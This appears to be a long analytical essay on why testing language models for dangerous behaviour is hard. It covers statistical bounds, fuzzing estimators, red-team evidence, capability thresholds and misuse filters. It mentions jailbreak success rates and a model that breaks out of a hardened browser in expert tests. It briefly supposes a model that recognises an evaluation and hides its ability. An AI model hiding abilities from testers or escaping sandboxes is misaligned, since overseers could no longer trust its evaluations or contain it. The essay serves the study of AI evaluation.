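However much effort testers put into a single task, there are far more possible requests than anyone could try, so they also have to choose which ones to give the model. Ordinary software can also have too many possible inputs to test. A computer that checked a billion pairs of 64-bit integers every second would need about 10^22 years to test every possible sum. Yet a few dozen tests are enough to convince most engineers that an addition function works.

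### Why a few tests are enough for addition

Engineers can trust a few tests of an addition program because they know how it works. It adds binary digits and carries, following the same steps for 3,141 + 2,718 as for 3,142 + 2,718. Engineers can therefore sort inputs into groups that the program handles the same way, called equivalence classes, and take one correct answer as evidence about the whole class. The classes for addition might be two positive numbers, two negative numbers, one of each, anything involving zero, and pairs whose sum doesn't fit in a signed 64-bit integer. To check a boundary between classes, a good tester will add 1 to 9,223,372,036,854,775,807, the largest signed 64-bit integer, and see whether the program handles the overflow as its specification requires.

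They also have a simple oracle, meaning a way to tell whether an answer is right. A second program can do the same sum, or subtract one number from the total and check that the result is the other number, so a machine can check millions of answers overnight without anyone looking at them.

Equivalence classes can be wrong, as when a tester puts 1900 in the same class as 2024 and misses a leap-year bug. But once a customer complains, an engineer can read the code, find the faulty line and redraw the classes.

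Testers have much less information about how a language model works than they do for conventional software. They can sort prompts by topic, language or length, but they can't tell from the model's billions of weights whether it will treat two prompts in one category alike. If it fails on one of them, they can't trace the failure to a faulty line of code. They also need an oracle, a way to decide whether an output is correct. In hacking tests the model either retrieves the flag or doesn't, but in other fields checking an answer may take laboratory work or an expert's time.

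### Why a crash test covers more than one crash

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) contrasts AI testing with car safety testing. A car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should also withstand one at any lower speed. Engineers can infer this because they know which quantities matter, such as the car's speed and construction, and how these affect the result. One severe test therefore covers a range of milder ones. Nobody can rank prompts by severity in this way, because nobody knows which features of a prompt determine the response.

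The researchers took 160 dangerous requests from AIRBench, a set of prompts based on government rules and company policies. They put each request into 20 formats, varying details such as capital letters, punctuation and the wording of the instruction around it, but not the request itself. They gave every version to 11 models and had another model judge the 35,200 responses. For most models, the share of safe responses differed by at least 5% between the best and worst formats, and for Mixtral 8x7B by as much as 20%. Any sensible scheme of equivalence classes would have put all 20 versions of a request in the same class.

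This evidence is fairly modest. With 160 requests, 5% is only eight, and the automated judge may have added some variation. The models were also small, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The experiment measured refusals, which show what a model tends to do rather than what it can do, but refusals also affect capability tests. One model refused to explain how to smuggle drugs when asked in one format but answered in another, so a tester who had tried only the first format would have had no evidence that it could answer.

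A frontal crash test reveals little about a side collision, so car testers run several kinds of test. But they can list the directions from which one car can hit another.

Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that, without a better understanding of how models work, there is no reliable way to bound the risk that a model with a good benchmark score will behave dangerously in use. That seems too strong, because statistics can bound this risk without any understanding of the mechanism if the test prompts are representative of those the model will receive in use.

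### What a clean result proves

A tester who can't divide the inputs into classes can still draw them at random and apply the 3/n rule. If a model fails on a fraction p of prompts, for example by giving dangerous instructions, the chance that n independent random prompts produce no failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, the test would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

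After 3,000 clean prompts, the upper bound on the failure rate is therefore 1 in 1,000. But deployed models receive billions of prompts a day, according to Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. At one billion prompts a day, a model that passed this test could still fail a million times a day. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, testers would need three billion clean prompts.

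Even the weaker bound requires the prompts to be independent. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version is more likely to refuse the others. Kaur (2026) applies the standard correction from survey statistics in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper about evaluations in which testers play the part of attackers. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the correction divides the sample size by 1 + 24 × 0.1, or 3.4. The 3,000 prompts then count as about 880 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 1 in 300.

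Published results often leave out what a reader would need to make this correction. In its report on Claude 2, for example, Anthropic said that four of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, and Kaur points out that readers cannot work out from the report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Users would want to know the rate per response, because responses are what they receive.

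The test prompts also have to match the operational profile. Kaur compared two well-known benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real messages. A clean result on one kind of prompt puts no limit on the failure rate for another unless there is reason to think the two rates are linked.

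The real messages came mostly from ordinary use, so the benchmarks might still be close to what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attackers' prompts to compare the benchmarks with. For ordinary use, developers can get more representative prompts by sampling their own records of past conversations or running a small trial release. But those records come from people using an earlier model, and people will try new things with a more capable one.

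### The same arithmetic in aircraft

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models, in systems where a failure can kill people. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a program with at most a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a program would run on average for about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it failed. Even a tester running 10,000 copies at once should expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

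Butler and Finelli also considered whether testers could extrapolate from the fall in the failure rate as programmers remove bugs, instead of waiting for failures. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six bugs. They extended the trend and found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years.

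How much testing a system needs depends on how many inputs it receives in service. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs the full 1.14 million years of testing, but one that receives a single input a month needs only 16 days. A model that receives a billion prompts a day gets about 11,600 a second. Most of its failures do far less damage than a failure in a flight computer, so it doesn't need to meet quite the same standard. Still, a developer that wanted to rule out even a few catastrophic answers a year would have a similar problem.

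Engineers who work on safety-critical systems accept that testing has this limit. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises the difficulty of demonstrating extremely high reliability that way. Engineers also rely on other evidence, such as reviews of the design and the development process. For a language model, that would mean evidence about its training or its internal workings, which nobody understands nearly as well as a flight computer's code.

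AI testers can at least run thousands of copies of a model at once, so running three billion prompts would be expensive but wouldn't take centuries. The harder part is the oracle, the means of determining whether each answer is correct. Butler and Finelli observe that this step often takes longer than running the program. A person judging one answer a minute without stopping would need about 5,700 years to judge three billion. Another model could do it much faster, but if it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 1,000, people would have about three million false alarms to check.

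### When somebody keeps trying

Random sampling represents ordinary use reasonably well, in which millions of people send prompts without trying to make the model fail. But someone who wants dangerous help will keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of working, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts works is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. After 3,000 attempts, it is about 95%. A simple script could send that many prompts in an afternoon, unless the developer noticed and closed the account.

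An average failure rate doesn't show whether someone could get a refused request to work by repeating it. If a model fails every time on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the rest, resending a refused prompt is pointless, but anyone who finds a prompt that works can reuse it as often as they like and post it online. The model's failure rate in use then depends on how many people copy that prompt.

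The 3/n bound helps estimate how often ordinary users will come across a harmful answer by accident, but it is a poor guide to what a determined attacker can get.

### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

Software researchers have found a way to estimate how much a test has missed, as well as count the failures it found. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares the inputs that a fuzzing tool generates to the insects that an ecologist collects in a rainforest. An ecologist who has only one specimen of most species has probably missed many others, while one who has several specimens of every species has probably found nearly all of them.

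The usual estimate of the chance that the next specimen belongs to a new species is f1/n, where n is the number of specimens collected so far and f1 is the number of species seen exactly once. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed this estimate during their wartime work on the German navy's Enigma cipher, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*.

Suppose testers send a model 10,000 random prompts, sort its failures into types, and find that 12 types appear exactly once. The chance that the next prompt reveals a new type of failure is then about 12 in 10,000, or 0.12%. This is because any of the 10,000 prompts was equally likely to come last, and the last prompt would have revealed a new type only if it was one of the 12 prompts whose type of failure appears nowhere else in the sample. If the model receives a billion prompts a day, about 1.2 million of them will produce a type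 of failure the test missed.

If the test finds no failures, f1 is zero and so is the estimate, which is too optimistic. Böhme gets around this by counting the paths that inputs take through a program as well as the crashes. He ran a fuzzing tool on libjpeg-turbo, a library that many browsers use to read images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the tool had found no crashes, but it had found 4,944 paths, including 447 that only one input had taken. The chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 7 in a million. After another 12 hours, it was about 0.8 in a million. An input that causes a new crash also counts as a new species, so the chance of finding a new crash can't be higher than these estimates.

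This works because software tools can assign each input a species automatically. One tool records the path the input takes, and another detects memory errors. With a language model, testers have to define the species themselves. If a model explains how to pick a padlock in one conversation and a car lock in another, a tester could count one type of failure or two. Finer distinctions tend to produce more types that appear only once, which raises the estimate, while very broad ones might reduce f1 to zero. The 0.12% in the example therefore depends on the choice of labels.

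The estimate also covers only the next input, not all possible inputs. Earlier researchers had objected that however long a fuzzing tool runs without finding a vulnerability, nobody can have any confidence that none exists. Böhme's method doesn't really overcome that objection. It puts an upper limit on how often the same tool would find a vulnerability if it kept running, using only the inputs it can generate. That helps an engineer decide when to stop, but it is much less reassuring when a human attacker may be using a different method.

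### What adaptive search does to the estimate

The formula f1/n assumes that every input comes from the same fixed distribution. Many fuzzing tools deliberately break this assumption. When an input reaches a new part of the program, the tool saves it and tries variations of it, which are more likely to reach nearby parts the tool hasn't seen. Exploratory testers and people who attack language models work in much the same way.

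Böhme's 2018 experiments suggested that the estimate performs well despite this. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimates designed for random inputs substantially understate the risk when the search is adaptive. An engineer who trusted them might stop a test that should run orders of magnitude longer. In an adaptive search, the probability of finding a particular error rises over time, so an estimate based on past inputs understates the chance that the next one will find something. If the 10,000 prompts in the example had come from a red team that followed up on whatever worked, the 0.12% wouldn't be a reliable estimate for the team's next prompt, or for an ordinary user's.

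*Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, by Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, offers a partial remedy. Its method shuffles the inputs within stretches of an adaptive run so that each stretch behaves more like a random sample. It then estimates how fast each stretch was finding new code and projects the trend forward. On four of five programs, its error was at least ten times smaller than the existing method's. It still needs the automatic record of which code each input reached.

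The estimate can also be too high, because a single input can reach a large, unexplored part of a program and produce many novelties at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an imaginary example in which the 100th input raises f1 from 4 to 1,021, so f1/n becomes 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. They instead count the inputs that contain at least one novelty. Three of the 100 do, so the estimate is 3%. On real programs, their method's median error was a fifth of the older method's. AI testers could similarly count a long conversation once when it contains several new types of failure.

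### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones and colleagues take a different approach that doesn't require sorting failures into types. A model can respond differently each time it receives the same prompt, so they consider the chance that a prompt draws out a given behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. This lets them distinguish a prompt that works once in a thousand tries from one that works once in a billion, even if a single try of each produces a refusal.

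They found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of prompts rises predictably as the set grows. If Q(n) is the level that one prompt in n exceeds, then −log Q(n) falls approximately as a power of n. The method fits this curve to the ten highest values in a small test, then extends it to the number of prompts the model will receive in use.

The table illustrates this with invented numbers, and its first two rows stand for test results. Going from 100 to 1,000 prompts raises the value from 10^−6 to 10^−4, which shrinks the size of the exponent by a third. The power law implies that each further tenfold increase in prompts will shrink it by a third again.

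| Number of prompts | Chance that the worst prompt works on one try |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 15 |

A test of 1,000 prompts, each tried once, would almost certainly have produced no failures. But the forecast suggests that a million prompts will include one that produces a failure about once in every 15 tries.

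To check the method, the researchers had a version of Claude write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst of up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some misses were large enough to bring the average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, to a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which extrapolated from all the prompts rather than the worst ten, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

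Even here, the researchers used an imperfect oracle. In most of the experiments, they calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence, so the same information worded differently didn't count. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword chosen for each substance, though an answer can contain the keyword and still be useless. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time.

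The method lets testers use results from mild cases to predict severe ones, a little like varying the speed in a crash test. But all the test prompts for a given substance came from a single instruction to Claude, and the forecast assumes that prompts in use come from the same source. Jones and colleagues say they didn't study attackers who change their prompts in response to the model. They also didn't check forecasts for more than about a thousand times as many prompts as the test used, so extending the curve to billions of prompts requires assuming that it keeps its shape.

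Testers could instead search directly for the worst prompt, or train the model further to bring out the behaviour. Jones and colleagues think this has the opposite weaknesses. A search may find a prompt so strange that nobody would ever send it, and may miss an easier one by looking in the wrong place. For a capability assessment, finding a strange prompt isn't much of a weakness, because if the prompt works, it still shows that the model has the ability.

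### What red-team results can and can't prove

Kaur argues that a safety benchmark's value depends on how rare the harm is, and that testers can calculate this value before they start, in reply to critics who sometimes suggest that such benchmarks are nearly worthless. The table gives the results for AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, and for larger tests, assuming that the prompts are independent. The last column shows how many prompts must pass, with no failures, to multiply by ten the odds that the true failure rate is half the given rate rather than the given rate itself.

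| True failure rate | Chance that 520 prompts all come back clean | Prompts needed to reduce that chance to 5% | Clean prompts needed to shift the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

A clean result on AdvBench is therefore good evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 100 on prompts of that kind. If the rate were 1 in 10,000, though, the result would almost certainly be clean anyway, so it would provide hardly any information. If testers can run at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't double the odds in favour of the lower rate once the failure rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare, because nobody has good measurements. But if one is that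 rare, people should look for another kind of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

Showing that one model is safer than another is even harder. Testers need about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench, they have a 23% chance. A developer could therefore be right that its new model fails half as often as the old one and still lack convincing evidence.

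Kaur admits that the mathematics is elementary and that the failure rates are assumptions rather than measurements. The paper is more interesting on adaptive red-teaming, where testers use what they learn from one prompt to write the next. A tester who sends 100 prompts this way has run one trial, not 100, because each prompt depends on the earlier ones. To run a second trial, a different tester has to start from the beginning.

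A single red-team campaign can provide as much evidence as thousands of random prompts if it distinguishes well between dangerous models and safe ones. Suppose that a red team would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it doesn't succeed, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine, because that result has a 10% chance with a dangerous model and a 90% chance with an acceptable one. Testers would need about 4,400 random prompts to get the same evidence at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

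A testing team's high success rate doesn't by itself make its failures strong evidence that a model is acceptable. If a team breaks 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones, its failure to break a model reduces the odds that the model is dangerous by only a third. Developers who publish only the share of attacks that worked leave out the success rate against acceptable models, and without it nobody can judge how much a failed attack lowers those odds.

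This seems the most promising answer to the problem of unlimited prompts, because it depends on how skilled the search is rather than on the share of possible prompts testers cover. But Kaur's percentages are illustrations, and real ones would be hard to get. To estimate the first percentage, a red team has to attack models known to have the dangerous ability, which serve as positive controls, as in drug trials. If the model under test recognises the evaluation and hides its ability, and the control models don't, that estimate will be too high. Estimating the second percentage requires models that everyone agrees are acceptable, and it's not obvious where those would come from.

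Small samples are a problem here too. If a team succeeds against nine of ten control models, its estimated success rate is 90%, but with 95% confidence the true rate could be as low as 61%. At 61%, a failed campaign would reduce the odds of danger by a factor of 2.3 instead of nine.

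## How can a model be assessed when the harm depends on the user's purpose?

Testers who knew exactly what a model could do still would not know how much harm it would cause, because people can use the same ability for opposite ends. Suppose two people give a model the source code of a file server and ask it, in identical words, to find a security flaw and write a program that proves the flaw is real. The best answer to both is the same program. One person runs the server for a hospital and wants to fix the flaw before anyone breaks in. The other wants to break in, steal the patients' records and demand a ransom.

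### Harm without a malfunction

Suppose a model writes the same program for an administrator and a thief. Software testers look for departures from a specification, and drug trials test for side effects in the intended patients. Neither approach works for the thief's program, because the model did what its developers trained it to do. Whether an error in the program is undesirable also depends on who receives it, since an error could hinder the thief as well as the administrator.

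Safety engineers have faced a milder version of this problem. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, trace their field back to about 1950, when engineers worried mainly about failures, such as a chemical process overheating. They mostly assumed that a system working as intended was safe. That assumption became harder to defend with self-driving cars, which operate in surroundings their designers only partly understand, and the car industry now has a separate standard for the safety of the intended function. But that standard mainly covers accidents, and a car maker can assume that most drivers want to avoid them.

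Engineers usually assess a product in its context of use. A humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on how hard it can push, because it touches frail people. In a factory, the most important control may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance staff come near. Some standards let engineers assess a component without knowing where it will be used, but McDermid and colleagues found this difficult even for an electric car motor. They would have had to analyse every arrangement a car might have, such as one motor per wheel, or one on the rear axle and two at the front. A general-purpose model has far more uses than a motor, so assessing it this way would probably be harder still.

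McDermid and colleagues also compare failure rates. Engineers may aim for no more than one unsafe failure in a million hours, while jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) sometimes succeed tens of per cent of the time. McDermid and colleagues point out that nobody can say whether that success rate is acceptable without knowing what the model is used for.

### Is safety a property of the model?

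Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, asking whether a model is safe makes no sense without specifying a context. Their main example is phishing, in which criminals might send an email that mentions an urgent deadline to trick the recipient into opening a harmful attachment. Nothing in the text is malicious, because the harm is in the attachment, which the model never sees. A developer could be sure that its model never wrote a phishing email only by stopping it from writing emails. People can also combine individually harmless answers for a harmful purpose.

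This argument holds even if safety training has no flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers may be able to fix jailbreaks, but a model that followed its rules perfectly would still write the email. A smarter model wouldn't necessarily do better. It might guess a request's purpose from hints in the conversation, but the thief can leave those out or say that he works for the hospital.

They draw several practical conclusions:

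- Most defences against misuse should be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of harmful web addresses.
- People should measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible.
- Red teams should stop asking whether a model can be misused, since "the answer is always yes", and give early warning of what attackers can newly do.
- Outsiders should lead this work. A developer that built the best possible attack tool might discover that its model is a good hacker, and then have to admit it was releasing the model knowingly.

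The exceptions are outputs that are harmful however they are used, such as sexual images of children. Narayanan and Kapoor also included intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew the example when a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether somebody consented. They still think a model can reasonably refuse to produce any nude images, because this would burden legitimate users much less than refusing to write any emails would.

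Given that concession, the dispute is partly about how much legitimate use a refusal would block. A developer can refuse a whole category of request if few people have a good reason to make it. Requests like the administrator's are a hard case because many people defend computer systems for a living and need to find the same flaws as attackers.

Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements for or against either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of this, since they say that training models to refuse isn't useless.

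### Why developers set thresholds anyway

Developers nevertheless choose precautions largely based on what a model can do, regardless of who uses it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for abilities that could lead to thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has comparable thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The table gives simplified versions of these thresholds.

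| Threshold | Whom the model would help | What it would make possible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | A novice with a basic technical background | Creating a known threat |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or producing a threat with no human help |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High | Not specified | Automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finding and exploiting useful flaws |
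| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | Anyone who can state a goal | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on such targets |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Making or obtaining, and using, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Developing a weapon as harmful as COVID-19 without one of the few hundred specialists it would otherwise need |

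The middle column covers users' skills and money but not their intentions. A threshold describes what could happen if someone who intends harm used the model, and the developer must then find a way to stop that person. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches its High threshold, and also during development for one that reaches Critical.

Developers consider context at this second stage. OpenAI estimates how likely severe harm is once the model is in use with its safeguards working. Anthropic recommends that developers present a strong argument that their models won't make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether those people use the product or steal the model's weights.

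Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its framework, but OpenAI still applied the existing thresholds the following month. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the first model the company had classed as Critical in cybersecurity. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also combined several unknown flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

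Capability thresholds have two advantages over waiting to learn how a model will be used. First, a model's abilities limit the harm it can help cause. A model that can't find software flaws is no use to a thief who needs them, although testers find it very hard to show that a model lacks an ability. Second, anyone who copies a model's weights gets its abilities without the developer's identity checks and monitoring, so an assessment that relied on those controls would no longer apply if someone stole the weights or the developer published them.

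Narayanan and Kapoor are right, though, that ability alone doesn't determine how much harm follows. Once OpenAI had established that Astra could break into hardened systems, people would have learned little more about the danger to hospitals from further tests of its hacking skill. That danger depended on who had access and how well hospitals defended themselves. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, seems to agree. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them.

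The two positions are therefore closer than they look. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor wanted red teams to warn people if models became able to automate a complex attack from start to finish, and OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds are meant to detect much the same capability. Narayanan and Kapoor also considered the marginal risk from open models that find software flaws to be low. That judgement now looks weaker, because models have since become much better at finding them.

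They also agree on measuring marginal risk, but they use different baselines. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is "net new", meaning that people couldn't cause the same harm with the tools available in about 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons makes a similar comparison with the best AI models of 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor would compare a new model with whatever already exists, which gives a better estimate of the harm from one release. But if ten developers each released a model slightly more dangerous than the last, each could truthfully say that it had added little risk, even if the total increase was large. A comparison with a fixed date would capture that total.

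### How often would a filter be right?

Developers can also run a separate filter that looks for malicious users. The difficulty is that such users are rare. Suppose that 1 user in 100,000 is malicious, and that a filter catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. With ten million users, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 malicious users | 90 | 10 |
| 9,999,900 other users | 99,999 | 9,899,901 |

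Only 90 of the 100,089 flagged users are malicious, so the filter is right about once in 1,100 flags. A developer could easily miss this in testing. If it tried the filter on equal numbers of malicious and innocent users, 99% of the flags would be correct, because the test would contain far more malicious users than the filter meets in practice. (An average over all ten million users would hide the 100 who matter most, which is also a problem for controlled trials.)

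A filter that caught every malicious user would barely help, since it would still be right only once in about 1,000 flags. The developer would have to reduce false alarms instead. For half the flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about one innocent user in 111,000.

A second check can clear many of the innocent users whom the first filter flagged. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first filter's, it leaves 81 malicious users and about 1,000 innocent ones, so one flag in 13 is correct. But the mistakes probably wouldn't be independent. The second filter would likely flag the administrator who asks for a working exploit for the same reason the first did.

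Getting better evidence helps more than reviewing the same evidence again. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an analyst investigating an account may have hundreds of requests to examine, and sometimes an actual attack to connect them with. This makes misuse easier to detect afterwards than from a single request as it arrives. But detection afterwards may be too late if the first attack is catastrophic.

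How much the false alarms matter also depends on what happens to the people flagged. Making 100,000 innocent users rephrase a question is a nuisance, but closing their accounts would be unreasonable. OpenAI does something in between with Astra, which refuses a wider range of security requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. OpenAI also warns that its safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including some that appears unrelated to cybersecurity.

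### What drug law does about misuse

Drug regulators face the same problem, because morphine relieves pain but people also take it to get high. They assess how attractive a drug is to people who would misuse it, then use the answer to decide who can have it and on what terms.

The FDA may ask for a study of a new drug's abuse potential if the drug acts on the brain. Researchers recruit people who have taken similar drugs recreationally. On separate occasions, the volunteers take the new drug, a placebo and, as a positive control, a drug that people are known to abuse. They rate how much they like each one without being told which is which.

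Drug trials that test abuse potential are unusual because their subjects resemble the people who would misuse the drug rather than its intended patients. Capability assessors do something similar when they act as attackers. But liking a drug is a reasonable sign that someone might abuse it, whereas a working exploit would please a system administrator testing defenses as much as a thief. A capability assessment can measure how useful a model would be to the thief, but that measurement doesn't distinguish him from the administrator.

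The American government assigns drugs with abuse potential to one of five schedules. Heroin is in Schedule I, for drugs with high abuse potential and no accepted medical use. The painkiller oxycodone is in Schedule II, so doctors can prescribe it but patients need a new prescription each time. The law can also put the same substance in two schedules. GHB, which criminals have used to drug their victims, is in Schedule I. Xyrem, an approved narcolepsy medicine made from GHB's sodium salt, is in Schedule III, but patients and their doctors must enrol in a special programme to use it, and only a certified pharmacy can supply the drug.

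Capability thresholds work much like drug schedules. In both cases, testers can measure a property without knowing the user's purpose, and regulators or developers can use the result to restrict who can use the product. This is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that safety isn't a property of the model, since abuse potential can be a property of morphine even if safety isn't.

### When a safer pill led to heroin

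OxyContin shows what can go wrong with restrictions based on one product. It is a slow-release form of oxycodone, and people who misused it often crushed the original tablets to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 its manufacturer replaced them with tablets that were hard to crush and turned into a gel when wet.

Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) studied the consequences in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*. They compared states where OxyContin misuse had been common with states where it had been rare, because the new tablets reached every American state at the same time and should have had more effect where there was more misuse to prevent. OxyContin misuse fell more where it had been common, but heroin deaths also rose faster there immediately afterwards. They concluded that the new tablets caused a substantial share of the increase in heroin deaths after 2010.

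In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (2019), Evans, Lieber and Power estimated that for each prescription-opioid death the reformulation prevented, one more person died from heroin. Comparisons between states can't entirely rule out other causes, such as changes in the heroin trade that affected the same states. But the timing and location of the heroin deaths both fit the reformulation as their cause, and it is hard to think of another explanation that would predict them so well.

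Cicero, Ellis and Surratt (2012) interviewed people in treatment for opioid dependence. About a quarter of those they asked had found a way to defeat the new tablets, and about two thirds had switched to another opioid, most often heroin. Similarly, a malicious user whose request is refused by an AI model can look for a jailbreak or use a different model. Testers who try to break a model's safeguards measure only how easy it is to find a jailbreak.

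An assessor should therefore compare a restricted model with what people would misuse in its place. The harm from switching could be much smaller than it was for OxyContin. Heroin is more dangerous than a prescription pill, but someone who loses access to the best hacking model will usually have to use a less capable one. Many OxyContin users were also dependent on opioids and couldn't easily stop, whereas a thief might give up. But if a free model is nearly as good, restricting the best one will inconvenience the hospital's administrator and do little to stop the thief.

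### Who gets the hacking models

Security testers have always assumed that an adversary exists. A hospital might hire a company to attack its network and report how it got in. The hospital can then fix the flaws the company found without taking anything away from legitimate users. But if a developer removed a model's ability to find flaws, defenders would lose the use of it as well as attackers.

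The security industry already sells dangerous tools to selected customers. Hired testers commonly use Cobalt Strike, a program that imitates an intruder. Its seller checks who buys it, but criminals use pirated copies. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers has better control, because customers never have a copy to pass on. It can also record every request, whereas a drug company has no such record of what happens to its pills.

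OpenAI's Daybreak programme, which gives approved organisations access to models for security work, relies on this kind of control. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue provides general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, and Daybreak Red provides models specially trained to find and exploit flaws.

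Red access allows far more than Blue or public access. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of a set of requests typical of defenders' work for the general public and 2.0% for Blue users, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a Red model built on Sol, complied with 95%. TechRadar couldn't verify these figures. If they are roughly right, testing only the public version would provide very little evidence of what an approved user can do. OpenAI's published results on Astra's hacking skills came from tests with Blue access, so they don't describe the default version.

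Astra's most advanced security features were initially available only to a small group of testers, with Blue users to follow. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak attempts to get prohibited security help, compared with 59% for Sol. It still failed to refuse about one attempt in twelve, though classifiers and monitoring provide further protection.

The hospital may be able to benefit without getting access to the model. Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* (2026) describes an OpenAI scheme in which 16 approved companies, including IBM and Cisco, use the models on their clients' systems. The clients receive only the results. Some medicines are restricted in a similar way. For example, patients take the antidepressant spray esketamine under supervision at a certified clinic and can't take it home. However, a regulator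 sets the controls on such medicines, while the controls in OpenAI's scheme, such as identity checks and logging, vary with the engagement.

A developer can vet users and still not know their purpose. Anthropic (2026) describes a 2024 plan to judge potential partners on their trustworthiness and the benefits of their intended use, and the company's current policy exempts some trusted users from its filters. Such vetting should exclude most thieves, but it can't rule out a dishonest employee or a stolen account. It may also exclude small hospitals that can't afford to hire an approved company and don't have the staff to apply on their own.

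Some evidence suggests that giving defenders access is worthwhile. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that Poland's computer emergency team used the company's models to help find six flaws in MikroTik router software. MikroTik released fixes, and the Polish team confirmed that they would stop attacks it had already observed. OpenAI chose this example, and it doesn't show how many attacks the same models might enable, but refusing all users would have denied the Polish team this help.

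In November 2026 OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-6 Cyber, to some Red customers first. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that some security researchers complain the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage, because attackers can use open-weight models (ones anyone can download) with the safeguards removed. This is the same problem as with OxyContin. Whether the researchers are right depends on how much worse the open models are at the attacks that matter.

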